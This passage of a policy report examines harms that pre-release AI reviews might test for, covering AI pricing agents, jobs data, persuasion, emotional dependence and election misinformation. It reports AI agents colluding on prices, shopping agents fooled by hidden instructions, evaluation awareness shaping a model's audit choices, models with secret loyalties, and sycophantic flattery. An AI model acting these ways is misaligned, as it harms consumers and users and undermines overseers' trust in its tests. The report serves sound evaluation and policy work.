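Competition law mostly deals with agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. If two real companies' agents emailed each other to fix the price of water, as the Arena models did, the authorities could use the messages as evidence. The companies could argue that they never approved the deal, but a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

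The law can also apply to a supplier that competitors share. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave its software private data and received recommended rents in return. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would limit the company's use of such data. This approach might not work against two shops that happen to use the same general-purpose model, since neither gives the other private information.

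Silent price-matching is the hardest case. It is generally legal for two petrol stations to avoid a price war just by watching each other's signs, because a court could hardly order a station to ignore a sign across the street. The same reasoning protects agents A and B. There is a good case for treating agents differently, because they can watch every rival at once and wait indefinitely, which could make high prices more common and more stable. But a prohibition would need to specify what an agent may do when its rival raises a price, and nobody has a simple rule for that.

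Some authorities can act without proving an agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can investigate a whole market and order changes if it finds that competition isn't working. It would first need to notice a problem, and records of how the agents chose their prices would help.

Asking the agent beforehand whether it will collude is not a reliable check. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it wouldn't. A merchant who relied on that answer could act in good faith and still end up charging the higher price.

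### When both sides use agents

Shoppers are getting agents too. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can make purchases through accounts that a user connects. Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Neither figure measures how many people let an agent spend their money.

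One might hope that tireless shopping agents would compare every offer and force prices down. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market. Some agents represented customers who wanted a particular meal or a contractor, and others represented the businesses. Each customer's agent had instructions to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. The researchers measured the customer's benefit, *U*, as

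*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what a suitable order is worth to her, *F* is 1 if the order has everything she asked for and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. If a suitable meal is worth $20 to her, getting it for $9 leaves her $11 better off. An unsuitable one at the same price leaves her $9 worse off.

The better models came close to the best possible result when the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

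The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from responding faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

Some businesses in the study tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, whereas GPT-4o and some smaller models sometimes sent every payment to the manipulator. Cyber reviewers might look for hidden instructions, which are a security problem, but they would have no reason to test for the agents' preference for the first offer, which occurs without an attacker.

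These were 2025 models, and newer ones may shop more carefully. The market was also static, so businesses could not learn from earlier sales. Real sellers would learn, and they may not need to conspire to benefit. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the same biases in shopping agents, leaving consumers worse off.

### Many traders, few models

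In financial markets, agents all selling at the same time is a greater danger than agents keeping prices high. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

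Similar agents are a risk because they may all sell at once. Suppose 50 funds each have a 10% chance of wanting to sell $100 million of a bond each day. If they decide independently, about five sell on an average day, and more than 12 sell only about one day in a thousand. If all 50 follow the same model's reading of the news, none of them sell on about nine days in ten, and on the other day they all try to sell, for a total of $5 billion. Average sales are $500 million a day in both cases, but there may not be enough buyers for $5 billion at once.

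Real funds would be less uniform, because they have different clients and limits and give their models different instructions and data. Traders also copied one another long before AI, so a supervisor would need to find out how much a shared model adds to the similarity in their trading.

Firms that depend on the same supplier can also fail together when its service stops working. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud service disrupted British banks such as Lloyds and Halifax, and many other companies. Regulation can also make an AI model unavailable. When US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of public access in June 2026, any firm whose agents ran only on that model would have had to find a replacement immediately. If many firms have the same back-up, it may not have the capacity to serve them all.

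Supervisors know too little about how common this dependence is. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all the model suppliers British financial firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data. It suggested indicators for tracking reliance on outside suppliers.

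Some financial regulators already have powers over technology suppliers. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has a similar regime, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any company under it. The committee also asked for AI-specific stress tests.

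### What a developer can test before release

Several of these behaviours would be fairly easy to test in a simulated market, but how much harm they do in a real market depends on who else takes part in it.

| Behaviour | Possible test before release | What depends on real use |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to suppliers or refusing refunds | One agent runs a simulated business | How closely its owner watches it |
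| Agreeing to fix prices | Several agents compete and can send messages | Whether rivals' agents accept such offers |
| Matching high prices silently | Several agents set prices repeatedly without messages | How many sellers there are and what their owners tell them |
| Accepting the first offer | The same offers arrive in a different order | Whether sellers start competing on speed |
| Trading alike | Different models and instructions receive the same news | How much money follows each model |
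| Failing together | None for a single model | How many firms share a supplier and have no back-up |

The test for bias toward the first offer is the simplest, since three identical offers should each win about a third of the time. The pricing test is harder to interpret because small changes in the wording of instructions altered prices in the Fish experiment, and a developer can't test every instruction a shop might write. The developer could at least test a few dozen ordinary instructions and publish the range of results.

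Testing combinations of models is also difficult. Ten models can form 45 pairs, and a developer generally can't test its new model against a rival's unreleased one. Government testers receive models from several companies, so they could test some of these combinations before launch.

Good test results are less reassuring when a model knows it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's auditors judged that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The small difference between the two Opus models is some evidence that test awareness alone doesn't explain why Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 never did, although the audits used different scenarios.

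After a model is released, competition authorities could check whether prices rise in markets where several sellers adopt agents, as economists did with German petrol stations. Financial supervisors would need to know which firms rely on which models and how quickly each could switch. A developer has part of this information in its customer records, but it can't see which customers also have a contract with a rival developer.

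## Jobs, wages and economic power

A shop that uses an AI agent to order stock and set prices may need fewer staff. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has already eliminated, partly because they measure different things.

Overall figures show that the US job market was weak in late 2026 but had not collapsed. In November, unemployment was 4.0%, with 6.9 million people out of work, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Average hourly pay was 3.0% higher than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation, according to the same report. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

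Layoffs and hiring are both low. In October, employers laid off about 1% of workers, near historic lows, and hired at a rate of 3.4%, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Openings rose most in finance and professional services, which are among the fields AI seems most likely to affect. Weak hiring may also have causes other than AI, such as the high interest rates and inflation that CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions.

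### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do, and compares workers of the same age across the groups.

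Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

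This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised that rate. Pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, but the data cover only base salary, so they would miss a cut in bonuses or shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to claim that AI caused the gap. Their own checks give several reasons for caution:

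- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Perhaps something else was hurting young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.
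- Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020. Of a relative decline of about 30 points, 13 only reversed the boom.
- A large government survey shows a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, it was 2.2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 13.2 points in the ADP data.

The last point seems the most serious, because ADP's sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. But the gap kept widening long after the pandemic boom had reversed, and adjusting for interest rates barely changed it. The gap was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as a helper. High interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

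Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the question remains open.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for the effect in unemployment instead, using the monthly government household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still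 no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed, even though an exposed occupation has one fewer entrant. She may also earn and learn less, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

### Why national totals show so little

Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. After 33 months, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI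 use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The economists compare their method to a detector that would notice a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. The payroll figures show how small the fire could be. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them started out in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points among those workers comes to

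0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012,

or at most about 1.2% of all the jobs in the sample. Growth among older workers can easily hide that, even if it has made it much harder for a 23-year-old to start a career.

Larger estimates depend more on assumptions. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers suspect that AI is involved, but say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would have stayed on its old trend, which is not certain. Still, the US has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million.

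Older workers may suffer more when they do lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs found AI layoffs hit workers aged 35 and over hardest, with job searches taking about five weeks longer. A study of hiring among young workers would not measure this.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies themselves attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026 alone, according to *Job Market* (Carter, 2026). If October was typical, companies have blamed AI for roughly one in 300 layoffs and discharges.

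Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers certainly didn't fall that much in five months. AI-attributed cuts made up about 40% of all cuts announced in May, but most layoffs are never announced. If total layoffs in May were close to October's, AI's share of them was about 2.5%.

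A company's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of their cause, partly because the company has reasons to prefer one explanation over another. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. It may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, rather than replacing them with it. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautioned that it was too soon to know how far AI was responsible, even where companies publicly blamed it.

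Companies can also have reasons to keep quiet about automation's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on official layoff notices if automation played a part, and in the first months employers left the box empty on hundreds of notices.

The count also leaves out anyone a company didn't hire, and the payroll study suggests that most of the effect comes from reduced hiring. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such losses, put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries in June. Meanwhile, construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend. Those jobs add to the national total, but they end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't quickly retrain as an electrician.

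So far, AI seems to have reduced opportunities for some young workers without causing large job losses overall, but that could change. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. Labour economist Guy Berger is less worried. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), he expects unpleasant disruption and falling wages for some workers, but probably no lasting mass unemployment.

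### Work as a source of power

Jobs also give people bargaining power, because employers need staff. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. When jobs are plentiful, workers can turn down a bad offer, and a government cheque doesn't give them the same leverage over an employer.

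*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this argument to politics. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have had reasons to keep ordinary people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, those reasons would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could ignore a general strike without losing much revenue, and the companies could use their wealth to win laws that favoured more automation.

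Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under, perhaps with catastrophic results. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, as each firm and ministry replaces people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the danger to the one facing oil-rich countries, whose rulers can live off oil revenue and have less reason to invest in their people. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, which suggests the danger can be avoided, but it already had strong institutions, and its government still needed Norwegians to do most of the country's work.

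Some critics doubt the first step, that AI will replace most human work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that powerful technologies take decades to spread through an economy, and that much human work will shift to supervising AI. The Budget Lab's economists think their results fit this view better than predictions of a "takeoff", in which AI advances very fast. Berger says that people who forecast both explosive growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the extra output is for.

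Another objection is that political power doesn't depend only on work. Pensioners have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. People might also own shares in AI companies, or use their own AI systems to organise and defend their interests. These are good reasons to think disempowerment is avoidable, but they don't guarantee that it will be avoided. Pensioners have only ever lived in states that depended on other people's work, and nobody knows how well voting rights would survive in a state that didn't.

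Current statistics don't show that the process has begun. Unemployment is 4%, so employers still need people. If it did begin, some early signs would appear in ordinary data, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

Power could also become concentrated much faster through a coup aided by AI, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but AI systems that did their jobs might not refuse. One of the main risks in the report is a model with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its users while working for the head of a company or government. A coup would still require control of physical force, so armed forces can reduce the risk by limiting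 what they automate.

Unlike most of the harms in this section, a secret loyalty is a property of the model, so a reviewer could look for it before release. A simple test would give a purchasing agent two identical offers, one from its developer and one from a rival, then swap the names. A model built to hide its loyalty would be much harder to catch, and auditors would probably need to inspect how the company trained it and who could change the training.

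### From a test result to a number of jobs

A review before release can estimate which work tasks a model can do, and tests such as GDPval already provide some of this information. It is difficult to predict from these results how the model will affect jobs.

Suppose a company has ten bookkeepers, and tests show that a new model can take over 40% of their hours. The number of bookkeepers it then needs is

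*L* = 10 × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*),

where *s* is the share of hours the model takes over and *g* is the growth in the amount of bookkeeping. If the amount stays the same, the company needs six people. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper and clients order 30% more of it, the company needs 7.8. If they order 67% more, it still needs all ten. The test provides only *s*, and even that is a maximum, since the company may want people to keep doing some of the work or to check the agent's.

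A capability estimate is still useful. The payroll study's main exposure ratings come from similar estimates of which tasks language models could help with. Young workers later fell behind in the occupations rated as more exposed, but the ratings could not show how large the gap would be or that experienced workers would mostly be unaffected.

### Usage data and official monitoring

Developers could fill part of the gap by publishing data on how customers use their models. Anthropic does this in its Economic Index, which matches a sample of requests to the tasks of different occupations. The index also separates "automative" use, where the model does the task, from "augmentative" use, where it helps a person do it.

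When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared automative use, augmentative use and total use together, only automative use had a clear link to falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. A test before release could hardly have revealed this, because the same model can write a whole report for one customer and comment on a draft for another. *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic report by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), combines evidence of what models could do in theory with evidence of what people use them for in a measure called "observed exposure".

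Data from one developer can mislead, however. The Budget Lab's economists found little correlation between exposure and use of Claude, whose users do an unusual amount of coding. They also found that about half of the use of Claude's chatbot was augmentative, while 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through its programming interface were automative. A developer that published only its chatbot data would make automation look much less common than it is. The economists want all the leading AI companies to share usage data from both individuals and businesses.

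Usage data can also come too late. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that firms may change their hiring plans before they install any AI. A manager who expects an AI agent to handle invoices next year might leave a vacancy unfilled now, and the developer's usage data would not show that decision.

Labour agencies and payroll companies can observe hiring directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by occupation and experience in ADP's payroll records, with monthly updates planned. Official surveys cover the country better, but they are often too small to give reliable figures for groups such as bookkeepers in their early twenties. Changes to survey questions can also make AI use hard to track over time. The Census Bureau's latest survey found that 25.0% of US workplaces were using AI, but the bureau had broadened the question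 in November 2025, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable.

Even basic job figures can change a lot. In early December, the government cut its estimate of new jobs in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. That reduction of 57,000 was more than eleven times the average monthly number of layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

| Source | When it becomes available | What it can show | What it misses |
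|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Before release | Which tasks the model can do | Whether employers will use it, and how demand will respond |
| Developers' usage data | Soon after release | Which tasks customers hand over completely | Hiring decisions, and use of other companies' models |
| Payroll records | Within months | Who is hired, who leaves and what they earn | The cause, and firms outside the sample |
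| Official surveys | Within months or years | National employment and unemployment | Small groups of workers |

Combining these sources would help more than perfecting any one of them. For instance, if a labour agency knew which occupations had the fastest growth in the use of AI to automate tasks, it could survey more people in those occupations.

Congress has shown some interest in better information. In a June 2026 brief for GovAI, Mittal and Manning looked at six bipartisan bills on AI and the workforce. The bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. They would also have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, which counts of announced layoffs don't include. But the companies would still decide what counts as AI-related,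 so the reports would share the main weakness of the voluntary statements. Asking for plain facts, such as how many junior bookkeepers a firm hired and which tasks it gave to AI agents, would leave less room for interpretation.

### Whether job loss could justify blocking a model

Many people would say, with good reason, that job loss is a matter for economic policy, not model reviews. New technology has repeatedly eliminated some jobs while wages and employment rose overall, and a model that replaces bookkeeping hours also makes accounts cheaper for small firms. A government can help the bookkeepers through taxes, unemployment insurance or training without denying the model to everyone else. Elected politicians should make those choices, and the hacking experts who run the US federal review have no special knowledge of them.

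Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Blocking a model would presumably count as a brake, but it would work poorly unless rival models also stayed off the market.

Forecasts are also too unreliable for such a decision. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. If a reviewer had blocked a model in the spring because of that warning, the summer's figures would not have supported the decision.

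The best reply to this objection is that some job losses might come too fast for economic policy to keep up. Legislatures can take years to change unemployment insurance, while a developer can update a model used by thousands of firms overnight. In an extreme case, a staged release might give workers and governments time to adjust. But justifying one would require evidence that the losses were likely to be large and sudden, and the evidence from 2026 falls far short of that. For now, the objection is a sound reason not to block a model over job losses.

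Frontier AI reviews should measure a model's effects on jobs, wages and economic power because economic policy needs the information. A labour ministry can't test a model before release or see how customers use it afterwards. The developer could send the ministry its results from testing the model on work tasks at launch, and usage figures every few months, without delaying the release.

This would be especially valuable if Goldman is right that companies wait for a recession to cut jobs. Layoff figures would then look reassuring until a recession began, while usage data could show earlier that many firms were already running agents alongside the people they might replace.

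## Manipulation, emotional dependence and wrong advice

Usage data can also reveal harm to a model's users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The company also added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests. Six months earlier, it had removed persuasion from the list of risks that could delay a release. The EU Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover emotional dependence, but the US federal review covers neither.

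### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each from "low" to "critical". In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

The second version, of 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it could lead to a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. Measurability was probably not the reason, since OpenAI had been grading persuasion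 for over a year. The company may have judged that the harm was not new, since propaganda is much older than 2021, or that it could be remedied, since voters can change their minds back.

OpenAI also argued that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It still bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. Both measures depend on catching people after a model is released.

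Some critics objected to the removal, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, instead criticized the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). This may be the more serious gap for persuasion.

### An experiment with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change people's minds on 707 political issues. The 76,977 UK participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with those of people who hadn't.

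A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than a short persuasive text by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). Telling a model to pack its arguments with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Further training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, whereas tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. After training for persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o. A reviewer who tested only the newest model, as its developer released it, would miss what a campaign could do with a cheap model trained to persuade.

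The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade because they produce "facts or factual claims" and explain things clearly. Good teachers also do this, so testers can't use a persuasion score to tell useful explanation from manipulation unless they also check whether the claims are true.

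It is much less clear how far a chatbot could swing an election. The participants were paid to have the conversation, while a voter at home can close the chat or never open it. Real campaigns would also face rival campaigns with their own chatbots. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on participants' opinions remained a month later, which is more than would remain if they had agreed only to be polite, but the researchers did not measure votes.

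Usage data suggest that people seldom invite this kind of influence. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for. That is at most 25 conversations in the sample, so the estimate is rough. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. If chatbots sway votes, they may do so mostly in contests that voters know little about and few researchers study.

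### Emotional dependence and the October 2025 figures

Ten days after dropping persuasion, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. People can enjoy a chatbot that is bad for them, so a developer can't rely on user satisfaction to detect this kind of harm.

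OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of crisis or emotional reliance. It did not give a total number of users, so the numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Sam Altman had given earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Earlier GPT-5's score on hard cases | Updated GPT-5's score |
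|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people who are already ill or lonely also use chatbots.

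An automated grader produced the scores by judging more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area against OpenAI's own definition of a good response. That definition is open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also kept offering older, less safe models alongside the updated one, as TechBriefly (2025) pointed out.

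In the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It did not name a score that would stop a release. According to a later update, OpenAI has developed evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, but these cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. Persuasion remains outside the Preparedness Framework, although the legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers harmful manipulation.

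OpenAI's current tests therefore check how a model responds to someone who seems too attached to it. For example, if a user writes that she prefers it to real people, the model should encourage her to keep up her friendships. Only a longer study could show whether she does. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week study of 981 people in 2025. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

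### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Wrong advice looks like the easiest of these harms to test, because an answer about a voter registration deadline is either right or wrong. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The testers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions.

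*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Claude got one answer in three wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. A smaller share, 5.9% of all the answers, could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This share is the better measure of harm, because an outdated detail often doesn't affect whether a person can vote. The products also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

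Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web version, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). If so, missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Even if Anthropic is right, the result matters to any organisation that builds a voter helpline on the developer interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

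CyberScoop described more favourable results from other testers, whose follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan found that two models' error rates had fallen to zero. A reviewer who counted only false statements would have found no fault with these answers, yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website.

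A good score at release can also go out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines and polling places differ by state, county and precinct and change with every election. A model released in spring may therefore not have October's rules. Demand for election information can also rise quickly. In Anthropic's October analysis, about 0.5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, but on Election Day the share was more than 5%. An error that affected few people all summer could then reach ten times as many, with no time left to correct it. This supports the case Metaxa and Engler (2026) make in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous monitoring of how AI systems affect politics.

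### Small rates at a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI. Google's AI summaries alone reach over two billion, many of whom may not realise that AI wrote the answer, according to Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). The number of people who get a bad response in a given week is roughly

*N* × *p* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of users, *p* is the share who have a risky kind of conversation and *q* is the share of those who get a harmful response. With a billion users, OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning, and an invented failure rate of 1%, that is

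1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.01 = 15,000

people a week. A model that behaves well 99% of the time with suicidal users would still fail a small town's worth of them every week.

Failures this rare are hard to find by testing a model on ordinary conversations. Suppose a model says something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who tried 1,000 typical conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 conversations with no failures.

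OpenAI avoids this problem by choosing cases that are likely to go wrong. These cases show whether a new model is better than the last one, but the company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A reviewer can't use them to work out how many people a release will harm.

Rare events are hard to monitor after release. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1,500 in a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector that correctly classified 99% of people with these signs and 99% of people without them would find 1,485 of the 1,500, but it would also flag 9,985 people who showed no such signs, so about 87% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. This difficulty is one reason to treat the company's percentages as estimates that could change a lot when its methods improve.

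### What a reviewer could test before release

A persuasion experiment is practical before release because each conversation takes minutes and a developer can recruit thousands of people online. The tester should compare the model with the developer's previous model and with a written text, and measure the accuracy of its claims in the same conversations. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, it would also make sense to test a version trained to persuade. A high persuasion score alone shouldn't block a release, since a model that explains things well would also score highly. There would be a much stronger reason for delay if the model had become more persuasive by making more false claims.

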